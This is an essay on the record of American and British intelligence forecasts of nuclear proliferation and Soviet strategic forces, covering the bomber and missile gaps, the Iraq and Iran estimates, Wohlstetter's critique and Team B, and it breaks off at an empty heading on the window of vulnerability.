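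Forecasts became much more accurate between 1958 and 1960. According to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 39 percent were correct in 1957 and 56 percent in 1958, but 92 percent were correct in 1960. Six of the 14 predictions that analysts stated as certainties in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. Most of the early errors were false alarms about friendly countries such as Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Miller credits the improvement to learning from those errors. He also checked whether satellites could explain it, but they were mostly photographing other countries.

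According to the appendix, about a fifth of all the judgments used words such as "could" or "might" and were too vague to score, so the 80 percent describes only forecasts clear enough to check. Planners most need precise forecasts, but judgments that named a period shorter than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, after Miller allowed for other differences between the cases.

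### A date that depends on a decision

Many nuclear forecasts give a time after a decision instead of a calendar date. In 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee said that India could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so. If *D* is the date of the decision and *A* is the adversary's own lead time, the threat date is

*T* = *D* + *A*.

Analysts can estimate *A* from reactors, laboratories and stocks of plutonium. To estimate *D*, they have to predict a political decision, and the threat won't materialize if a government never decides to build a weapon.

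*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) examines American forecasts of whether India would decide to build nuclear weapons and how many it could have. In October 1964, just after China's first test, analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to build weapons within a few years, and thought it could have about a dozen by 1970. They overestimated India, which did not have such an arsenal for another two decades.

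By August 1972, American analysts' forecasts were much more accurate. They thought there was a roughly even chance that India would test a device in the next several years and call it a peaceful explosion, and that the test could come anywhere from a few days to a year after a decision to hold it. India restarted work on a device that year and exploded one in May 1974, calling it peaceful. But the United States had been paying less attention by then, and nobody gave warning. British analysts had said in 1969 that they could give six months' notice of an ordinary atmospheric test, but that India might hide preparations for a simple demonstration.

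Both countries had also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After the test, analysts expected India to build weapons sooner than it did. Within ten years, they had erred in both directions while looking at mostly the same facilities. Bollfrass found that more information about a country's facilities helped analysts describe them, but more information about its intentions did not reliably improve forecasts.

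### Iraq and Iran

Analysts first underestimated Iraq's nuclear program and later overestimated it, and the first error contributed to the second. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a much larger program than American intelligence had known about. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used for its first bomb and then abandoned. Analysts had largely ignored this method, an example of mirror-imaging, or assuming that another country will make the same choices as one's own.

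In the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002, by contrast, U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated the threat. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and, without nuclear material from abroad, would probably be unable to make a weapon until 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. Analysts who knew that Iraq had once fooled inspectors were slow to believe that inspections had since worked. Iraq made the problem worse by keeping its capabilities unclear in order to deter Iran.

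American forecasts of an Iranian bomb kept moving later. In 1992 the CIA thought Iran could have a bomb by 2000. By 2005 the American estimate had moved to the early or mid-2010s. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003 and would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. Iran had not built a bomb by any of these dates.

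The 2007 forecast was about material, and on that measure it was about right rather than an overestimate. By 2013 American officials believed that Iran could produce enough for one bomb in two or three months, but Iran had not decided to take the remaining steps. In the terms used for India, the analysts had estimated *A* fairly well, and people who read the date as a forecast of a bomb had assumed a value for *D*.

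### When policy changes the outcome

Other governments were also trying to stop Iran from getting a bomb. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, a computer program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. An agreement in 2015 capped Iran's enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. A forecast that Iran will have a bomb by a certain year "if nothing changes" may be correct when analysts make it and still not come true, because its readers act on it.

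Whether a single country acquires a nuclear weapon can change the score of a whole group of forecasters. *Long range subjective probability* examines predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, and their advantage grew when the researchers rescored the same forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022.

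The difficulty affects overestimates more than underestimates. Governments use sanctions, treaties and sabotage to delay nuclear weapons, and a delay makes an accurate warning look too early. Some of the nine overestimates in Montgomery's count may therefore include programs that outside pressure slowed. This can't explain the Soviet underestimate, because nothing the US government did in response to the forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 made the bomb arrive sooner.

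The claim that policy worked can also be used to excuse any false alarm. One test is whether the policy affected the predicted step. Stuxnet broke centrifuges, so it could have delayed uranium enrichment, but it can't explain why Iran stopped designing weapons six years earlier.

West Germany is harder to judge. American analysts in the late 1950s wrongly predicted that it would seek its own bomb or join a European one. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* lists fear of its allies' reactions, especially that of the United States, among the reasons West Germany held back. American pressure may therefore have helped turn a reasonable forecast into a false one. But the 1960 and 1961 estimates, which correctly predicted that West Germany would hold back, did not mention American opposition.

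## What did the bomber gap and the missile gap get wrong, and what did they cause?

In the 1950s American analysts had to forecast how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would have in each future year, and they twice predicted a large Soviet lead that never came. The first false alarm, the "bomber gap", lasted from about 1955 to 1958. The "missile gap" replaced it and lasted until September 1961.

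### The bomber gap

In July 1955, ten new Soviet jet bombers, which NATO called Bisons, flew past the stands at an air show near Moscow. Once out of sight, they circled back with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. In a JFK Library panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that analysts combined what they saw at the show with the floor space of Soviet bomber factories.

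The estimates of 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Analysts knew too little about current production and assumed the Soviet military needed a large intercontinental bomber force.

The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. Its analysts then studied the aircraft factories, with the help of U-2 spy plane photographs, and found that the factories could not be producing so many bombers. By 1958 the gap had disappeared from the estimates.

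The scare had already affected American production. The Air Force pressed for faster output of its new B-52 bomber, and in 1956 Congress gave it about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. The Air Force eventually bought almost 750 B-52s. It had been buying them since before the air show, so the scare sped up an existing program and probably enlarged it.

The analysts gave up their forecast of Soviet bombers more easily than their belief that Moscow wanted the means for a surprise attack. Kaplan pointed out that an early forecast of 500 Soviet bombers by 1961 gave way to a forecast of 500 missiles. The Soviets now seemed to the analysts to have skipped the bombers to build missiles.

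### The missile forecasts

American analysts began with a good forecast. Between October 1954 and March 1957, they expected the first Soviet ICBMs to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 1960 or 1961. The Soviets then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In a special estimate that December, analysts predicted an earlier IOC, between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and judged that the program might be running "on a 'crash' basis".

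The table shows how the forecasts changed. The 1957 estimate counted missiles, and the later ones counted launchers ready to fire. The figures come from Garthoff; the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 review by CIA official Howard Stoertz; and Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
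|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | could have 500 | – | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
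| September 1961 | the same month | 10–25 | dissented, expecting faster growth | agreed | about 4 |

By early 1960 the analysts again had the date of Soviet initial operational capability (IOC) roughly right. They assumed, for planning purposes, that the Soviets had reached it on 1 January 1960 with about ten missiles. The first Soviet ICBM did go on duty that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Garthoff puts IOC in 1961, and notes that even then the Soviets had fewer than the ten launchers the American definition required. But the February 1960 forecast of missile numbers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

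The Air Force at first dissented about later years. In February 1960 its figure for mid-1961 fell inside the agreed range, but its figure for mid-1963 was almost 200 launchers above the top of that range. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, accepted that the Soviets were not running a crash program. But he thought they wanted decisive superiority, which would require a larger force, and he objected to the view that they wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed certain.

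The Army and Navy forecast lower numbers and were closer to the actual numbers each time. Their August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the actual number. The estimate containing that forecast had 36 dissenting footnotes, and it charted the competing forecasts as three separate programs because the agencies could not agree on one.

### From flight tests to imaginary launchers

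American radars and listening posts monitored the Soviet test range. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the national estimates, was confident that they had detected virtually every successful ICBM and space launch. Engineers could use data from these launches to work out the missile's range, guidance and warhead weight.

Kent thought the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that the analysts would rather have given no numbers. But the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, so "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers". Seven years later, Stoertz's review also acknowledged that the agencies would have preferred not to project quantities, but did so because of the importance of the threat and the "pressure of US defense planning needs".

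In an annex to its June estimate, the CIA (1961) explained that analysts could start from good information on factories and air units when estimating bombers. For missiles, they relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about how the Soviet military planned its forces. The February 1960 projection of 140–200 launchers depended heavily on such ideas. Analysts matched the low end of the range to the output of one missile factory and the high end to the output of two. A planner might have read the range as uncertainty about a count, but nobody had counted any launchers.

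The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they were testing, the SS-6. It was a good space rocket but awkward as a weapon, because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities and used supercooled fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks. The CIA later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a second generation.

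There were signs of this decision in the test record. In November 1958 the Hyland panel, a group of outside missile experts who advised the CIA, expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, but it still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962. The agencies also disagreed about a long pause in testing. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile was in trouble, while the Air Force thought the Soviets had finished testing and were already deploying it.

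The analysts assumed a large program and projected a smooth rise from the first launchers to the last. The real force stayed at four launchers for about a year, reached 38 by mid-1962, and grew quickly only when the new missiles arrived.

### Finding nothing

In early 1960 an interagency group examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible. The analysts explained the lack of launch sites by pointing out that U-2 flights had not covered much of the country. The Air Force argued that intelligence collection was missing a substantial program.

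Stoertz recorded the reasoning behind the estimates, which was that an absence of firm evidence did not show an absence of missiles. That is correct, but a failed search should still change the odds. Suppose an analyst thinks a large program and a small one equally likely, and let *a* be the chance of finding no sites if the program is large and *b* the chance if it is small. After a search finds nothing,

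P(large program) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a search would miss every site of a large program 60 percent of the time and every site of a small one 95 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of a large program from 50 to 39 percent. With much better coverage, those miss rates might be 5 and 50 percent, and finding nothing would lower the chance from 50 to 9 percent.

The analysts had reason to think *a* was fairly low even without full photographic coverage. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and a large number of factories. Parkinson and Potter write that his team could explain why it hadn't found the launch sites, but not why it saw no signs of such an effort. Even so, the main estimate hardly changed between February 1960 and the presidential election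 that November, and it was cut sharply only in 1961.

Soviet deception partly took the place of the missing evidence. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper in June repeated the claim as fact. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He may also have known what they believed. The historian John Prados said at the JFK Library that a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, William Whalen, had access to the American estimates.

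Nearly everyone in American intelligence also thought the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack, which forty or fifty missiles could not do. According to Kaplan, CIA analysts were slow to accept such low figures because accepting them meant giving up their view of Soviet aims.

### Soviet possibilities and American plans

The missile gap compared two different kinds of numbers. The American figure was usually the number of missiles in the approved program, while the Soviet figure, until 1960, was the number the Soviets could build. The most one country could build will usually exceed what another plans to build, so this comparison could show a gap even between two equal powers.

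The public figures were higher still. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article of the time, repeated the columnist Joseph Alsop's figures of 500 Soviet ICBMs to 30 American ones in 1960 and 1,000 to 70 in 1961. The United States had its first Atlas ICBMs ready in September 1959, and according to the Arms Control Association it never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

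In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress that the estimates would now describe what the Soviets would probably do. This made the forecasts more useful, but it also lowered the numbers in an election year. A year earlier his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearings, demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick". Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, replied that new evidence accounted for part of the change. As late as June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have.

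### The same evidence in London

British analysts used very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate than the American ones. O'Daly's thesis, *Living in the Shadow* (2016), also finds that they did not inflate the size of the Soviet long-range bomber fleet. Poor evidence therefore cannot fully explain the American error. Where evidence was lacking, the two countries' analysts made different assumptions about what the Soviets would do.

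The British record was much worse on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain from Soviet territory. Good judgment about one weapon did not ensure good judgment about another, even when the same analysts were studying the same country. Analysts in both countries were also slow to change their views.

In 1960 the British government canceled Blue Streak, the ballistic missile it was developing, partly because of these estimates of the Soviet missile threat. O'Daly finds that the estimates proved inaccurate. Britain went on to rely on American missiles for its nuclear force.

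### How new evidence settled the matter

More analysis alone would not have settled whether there was a missile gap. In February 1960 Inlow reported that only 10 to 12 CIA analysts were working full-time on ICBM deployment, but he doubted that two or three times as many would get much further within a year or two. The CIA set up a task force of about 30 anyway. In October the task force's chief, Edward Proctor, reported that it had made no breakthrough and that he did not foresee one.

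The U-2 might have provided one, but Eisenhower had stopped flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy because he was worried about Soviet protests and hoped for arms control talks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His route would have taken him over Plesetsk and Yurya, where the Soviets were building ICBM sites. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs could have revealed the second-generation missile and so cast doubt on the estimates.

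Satellites replaced the U-2 that August. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, reports that the Corona program's first successful camera mission produced more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but coverage mattered more. To show that the Soviets had few launch sites, analysts had to see nearly every place where one might be.

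Other evidence explained why the sites were missing. In October 1960 a new missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces and many others. Soviet radio blamed his death on an air crash, but analysts noticed unusual flights to the test range and slowly pieced together what had happened. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing a successor to the SS-6. The new missile, which analysts called the SS-7, was smaller and used storable fuel, so Moscow had a good reason to wait for it.

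Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met American and British officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many. In the June estimate, analysts lowered the numbers but still could not tell whether they had found so few launchers because the Soviets had hidden them or had built few.

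Satellite photographs taken in June and July made the second explanation much more likely. They showed two ICBM complexes, and coverage of other suspected sites showed either no missiles or early construction. When the Hyland panel met again in early September, it judged that no more than 25 launchers were operational. On 21 September a new National Intelligence Estimate put the number at 10 to 25 and projected little growth in the following months. The Air Force still dissented, believing the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 until the new missiles were ready.

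### What the estimates caused

The Gaither report, the first big American response to the missile scare, came before the December 1957 estimate. Eisenhower had asked a committee, originally led by the businessman Rowan Gaither, to study early warning and the protection of civilians, but its report went much further. It reached him on 7 November, about a month after Sputnik, and warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, dispersing and protecting the bombers, and building fallout shelters across the country.

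Eisenhower rejected most of the spending, but the report's contents soon leaked to the press. Democrats used the leaked report and Khrushchev's boasts to charge that the administration had let the country fall behind. John F. Kennedy made this charge in his 1958 Senate campaign and again in 1960, when he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association's article cites research that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what administration officials told him. Nobody can show that the missile gap decided the 1960 election, which was close enough for many things to have decided it.

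The scare had a clearer effect on weapons programs, although the United States had started most of them earlier.

| Program | Start | First in service | Main change after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas ICBM | top national priority from 1955 | September 1959 | larger planned force |
| Titan ICBM | 1955 | 1962 | larger planned force |
| Polaris submarine missile | 1956 | November 1960 | delivery moved forward from about 1963 |
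| Minuteman ICBM | approved February 1958 | October 1962 | full development approved |

Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programs that the United States started or sped up because of the Soviet successes of 1957. Much of this would probably have happened without the secret estimates, because everyone knew about Sputnik. Stoertz claimed that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He had an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports him. The estimates made it harder to argue for slowing down afterwards, because both the administration and its critics used them in public.

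Minuteman also shows that a program started in response to such a forecast can arrive too late. It took four years and eight months to go from approval to first service. The December 1957 estimate said that the Soviets could have 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961. To meet even the later date, the program would have had to start in the autumn of 1956, a year before Sputnik. Minuteman entered service 15 to 27 months after the forecast dates. Only quicker measures could have helped in time, such as accelerating Polaris or keeping more bombers ready to take off.

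Kennedy's decisions are the hardest to attribute. Within weeks of taking office, McNamara had found no Soviet lead, yet in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The September estimate did not reverse the expansion, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A belief that the Soviets were ahead cannot explain orders that officials placed after learning they were not. The reasons had to include Kennedy's campaign promises, pressure from the Air Force and Congress, and fear of what the Soviets might build later. The missile gap had helped to create some of those pressures.

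### Was overestimation good insurance?

Kennedy said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country to "err on the side of security". In Garthoff's account, many analysts agreed, believing that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. The argument is strong for late 1957, when the Soviets had just become the first to test an ICBM, American bombers sat on a few unprotected bases, and nobody could photograph most of the Soviet Union.

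Wanting insurance against a larger threat does not justify building it into the estimate. Garthoff points out that policymakers were responsible for choosing between the most likely threat and the most dangerous one, but that intelligence officers sometimes made the choice for them by leaning toward the worst plausible case. If analysts raise a number to be safe and planners then prepare for the worst, they count the same risk twice, and no one can tell how much insurance the country is buying. The February 1960 figure of 140 to 200 launchers was supposed to be the *probable* Soviet force. An honest estimate would have given a much lower probable figure alongside the worst case and warned how little anyone knew.

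Some of the weapons bought as insurance were also more useful than others. A submarine at sea was hard to destroy whether the Soviets had 50 missiles or 500, so Polaris was worth having even though the forecast was wrong. Minuteman missiles in hardened silos offered similar protection. The case for buying more of the first missiles, Atlas and Titan I, was weaker because they were slow to fuel and often stood on poorly protected sites. The Air Force had retired both by 1965.

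Garthoff also objects that the estimates treated Soviet forces as if nothing the United States did would affect them. A large American buildup could give Moscow a reason to build more. Many historians think Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The Soviet ICBM force leveled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65 and then grew rapidly, at a time when American estimates had begun to run too low. In 1971 it reached 1,450 missiles, the number the Air Force had forecast in 1961 for mid-1966. This sequence is consistent with a Soviet reaction but does not prove one, since Penkovsky had already described a national effort to build missiles before the American expansion was complete.

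In a 1967 speech, McNamara defended buying Minuteman and Polaris as a hedge. According to a summary by Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he said the Soviets had few ICBMs in 1961 but had the technology and factories to build many more. He also conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

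## Did American estimates of Soviet forces improve after 1961?

After 1961, American analysts became much better at counting Soviet missiles, but they remained poor at forecasting how many the Soviets would build. Satellites could photograph a launcher once construction had begun. To forecast further ahead, analysts still had to judge how large a force Soviet leaders wanted. They had guessed too high in the late 1950s, which produced the supposed missile gap, and they guessed too low through most of the 1960s.

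The table compares forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers in the national estimates with the numbers the Soviets later had, as Garthoff reports them.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
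| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In every row, the actual Soviet force exceeded the top of the estimated range. Even the Air Force, which had greatly overestimated the Soviet force a few years earlier, expected only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970. The estimates in the table were much better over short periods. The 1963 estimate, for example, was accurate through 1965.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the forecasts of the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as those of the 1950s had been too high, but the error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force. The worst forecast of the 1960s missed by more launchers than that comparison suggests. The middle of the October 1964 range was about 820 launchers too low, an error equal to 60 percent of the actual force. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 had been about 310 too high,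 but that error was more than three times the size of the actual force.

### Why the forecasts ran low

Analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles would have provided. In 1964 the agencies agreed unanimously that Moscow would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. They repeated this judgment for the next four years, with only a mild objection from the Air Force in 1966.

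Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs to do it. Mirror-imaging, or assuming the Soviets would act as the United States did, would have given a better forecast. The CIA history adds that analysts did not see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

Mirror-imaging did cause a large error in estimates of shorter-range missiles. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, and they expected the Soviets to have the same priorities. In February 1960 analysts thought the Soviets would stop at 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and other nearby targets, but the Soviets built 709. By March 1963, when most of the sites were finished or under construction, analysts correctly forecast 700 to 750.

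Analysts gave much wider ranges once they had seen the size of the ICBM buildup. In 1970 their projections for future years ran from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers, which Garthoff calls too broad to be of much use. Planners could at least see from such a range how uncertain the projections were. The uncertainty largely disappeared in 1972, when the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers on both sides. Forecasts of launcher numbers were accurate for the rest of the decade because the Soviets kept to the limit.

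### McNamara's lead-time argument

McNamara argued in 1967 that because weapons take years to build, the United States had to plan for a greater threat than it expected. When a countermeasure's lead time is longer than the warning time, a government can still be ready in time by starting before it has any evidence of the threat, or by doing the slow development work in advance so that the countermeasure can be deployed within the warning time.

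McNamara used the second method for penetration aids, which are devices such as decoys that help a warhead get past missile defenses. In *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, his memorandum on strategic forces for fiscal 1967 to 1971, he proposed developing them so that the United States could deploy them "if needed, within intelligence lead times" on a Soviet defense. The United States would buy them in quantity only if the threat appeared.

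By the start of 1967, McNamara's program also included producing and deploying Minuteman III, an ICBM carrying three separately aimed warheads. Such warheads, known as MIRVs, give a missile defense many more objects to shoot down. He planned to replace every Minuteman I missile by fiscal 1972.

Of the Soviet defenses, American planners worried most about the "Tallinn" system, the disputed chain of launchers in the northwestern Soviet Union. Its missile, the SA-5, worked best at high altitude, while American bombers planned to attack at low altitude. Some analysts in the Air Force and the Pentagon reasoned that the Soviets would not spend so much on a weapon that could do little against bombers, so it had to be meant to shoot down missiles.

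It was an air defense weapon. In Garthoff's account, the analysts had judged Soviet air defenses mainly by the threat from American strategic bombers, while the Soviets also had to worry about aircraft based in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Analysts also overestimated the Soviet missile defense program. In the late 1960s they described a possible force of up to 7,000 interceptor launchers. The Soviets deployed a system only around Moscow, where a 1972 treaty and its 1974 protocol limited them to 100 launchers.

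The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 anyway. McNamara's argument is a good reason for developing them, because a working Soviet defense could have weakened the American deterrent before the United States could respond. It is a weaker reason for continuing to deploy them after 1972, when the treaty had ruled out a nationwide defense. Fear of a Soviet defense was probably not the only motive. Garthoff points out that adding warheads increased American superiority more effectively than adding missiles would have.

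The lead-time argument worked better for Soviet ICBMs. The United States had underestimated the Soviet ICBM force, but McNamara's margin covered at least the first upward revision of the forecasts. The same argument contributed to an American overreaction when the country overestimated Soviet defenses. Applying it well requires a way to stop or shrink a program when the feared threat doesn't appear.

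The argument is also little help in predicting how an adversary will respond. McNamara wrote in another draft memorandum that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a possible first-strike threat. He thought the Soviets were putting their new SS-11 missiles in hardened, dispersed silos for that reason. The Soviets deployed their own MIRVs in 1975. They might have done so whatever the United States did, but American planners now had to worry whether their silos could survive an attack.

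### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

By the early 1970s, many critics of the arms race believed that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so pushed the Soviets to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, tested the first of these claims. He collected 51 newly declassified predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the defense secretaries' annual statements between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with official counts made after the Soviets had deployed the weapons.

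Wohlstetter used only predictions that went beyond launchers already under construction. In a sequel (Wohlstetter 1974), he explained that these longer forecasts generally mattered most for American decisions. He preferred the defense secretaries' figures to the secret estimates because the secretaries had used their figures to justify their programs. The secretaries had also said that the top of their range was higher than anything in the national estimates, which should have made underestimates less likely.

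Wohlstetter found that the predictions had been systematically too low. For example, the February 1962 forecast for mid-1967 was 350 to 650 ICBMs, but the Soviets had nearly 700 by then, and the number was rising quickly. He added that the "missile gap" had been a mistake about ICBMs alone. American underestimates of shorter-range missiles for 1963 had roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs.

He also questioned whether overestimating a threat necessarily leads to a larger force. A government that expects an overwhelming threat may decide that responding would be futile, as McNamara did when he argued against a heavy missile defense. Underestimating the threat may instead lead a government to start an ambitious program it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

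Wohlstetter's articles started a long argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts his claim that countries moving in different directions could not be in a race. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied that the two countries were on a treadmill together, and that the United States should try restraint and see whether Moscow followed.

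One reply to Wohlstetter's claim about direction is that he counted the wrong things. By Garthoff's count, the Soviets added 1,050 missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, after the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then stopped adding missiles and put more warheads on the ones it had. In 1980 it still had more warheads and bombs on its long-range forces than the Soviet Union, 9,200 compared with 6,000.

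Wohlstetter disproved the claim that American forecasts were always too high. But officials repeated much the same misjudgment about the same Soviet buildup year after year, so the errors in his 51 predictions were not independent. His sample also left out missile defenses, which analysts overestimated during the same decade. His evidence supports raising the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, but not adding a margin to every forecast.

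### The CIA's review of February 1976

In February 1976, three reviewers working for the CIA evaluated the national estimates of Soviet strategic forces from 1966 to 1975. Their conclusions appear in Garthoff's selection of documents. The reviewers compared past judgments with what the agencies believed in early 1976, so they could not detect any mistake that the agencies were still making.

Analysts had done well at identifying new weapons. They usually worked out a weapon's main characteristics soon after testing began and well before initial operational capability (IOC), which gave planners useful warning. One exception was a submarine missile that they credited with a range of about 3,100 nautical miles, and 3,500 at most, until it flew 4,200 in late 1972. They also argued for years about the SA-5 and about whether the Backfire bomber was meant to reach the United States.

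The analysts' worst mistakes concerned the size of future forces. The reviewers thought analysts had overestimated the obstacles to matching American missile numbers and underestimated the political, institutional and military pressures in Moscow to keep building. In this, the reviewers conceded much of Wohlstetter's case. They also found that analysts had overestimated Soviet plans for missile defense, partly because the Soviets had deployed other expensive defenses with serious weaknesses.

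Forecasts of the quality of Soviet missiles had a mixed record. Analysts foresaw that the Soviets would develop MIRVs, but not that their new missiles would carry much heavier loads. They also expected high accuracy sooner than the Soviets achieved it. A force can destroy more silos by firing more warheads or by aiming better, so underestimating the loads tended to make the predicted date of danger to American silos too late, while overestimating accuracy tended to make it too early.

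### Team B

This review did not satisfy critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the estimates were complacent and wanted other experts to write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but George H. W. Bush, who replaced him in 1976, agreed to the board's request.

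Three outside panels took part. One examined Soviet air defenses, and another examined missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and became known as "Team B". While the regular analysts were preparing the December 1976 estimate, Team B criticized their draft and wrote an alternative. Its members started with a more suspicious view of Soviet aims than the CIA's analysts, so the exercise compared assumptions more than methods.

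Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence as Americans did. Team B believed the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It concluded that they might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. It also made several claims that later evidence could test.

| Team B's claim | What happened, according to Garthoff |
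|---|---|
| About 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| The CIA was wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile ICBMs | the Soviets deployed none |
| The Soviets would field a mobile missile defense | they did not |
| The civilian economy would not limit strategic forces | the Soviets had just slowed the growth of military spending and kept it slow for nine years |

Team B also worried about Soviet attempts to detect submarines by means other than sound. American intelligence had found no evidence of a working system, and the panel treated that lack of evidence as ominous. As with the missing launch sites of 1960, finding nothing should have lowered the panel's estimate of the danger at least a little.

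Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, and that its errors on specific weapons always overstated the threat. He is a former CIA analyst and so not neutral, but the bomber numbers and spending record do not depend on his opinion.

Pipes later said that his panel had addressed only Soviet strategy for nuclear war, and that events had proved it right. The political scientist Richard Betts distinguishes between how the Soviet military planned to fight a war and whether Soviet political leaders wanted one. He agrees with Team B that Soviet military doctrine was plainly offensive if war came, but says there was much more evidence that the political leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war at almost any cost.

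In Garthoff's view, the exercise had little direct effect on the official numbers. It encouraged the military intelligence agencies to dissent more strongly about Soviet aims, and it made some of the CIA's language more cautious. Someone also leaked its conclusions to the press, and they helped the campaign against détente.

### The window of vulnerability and the MX

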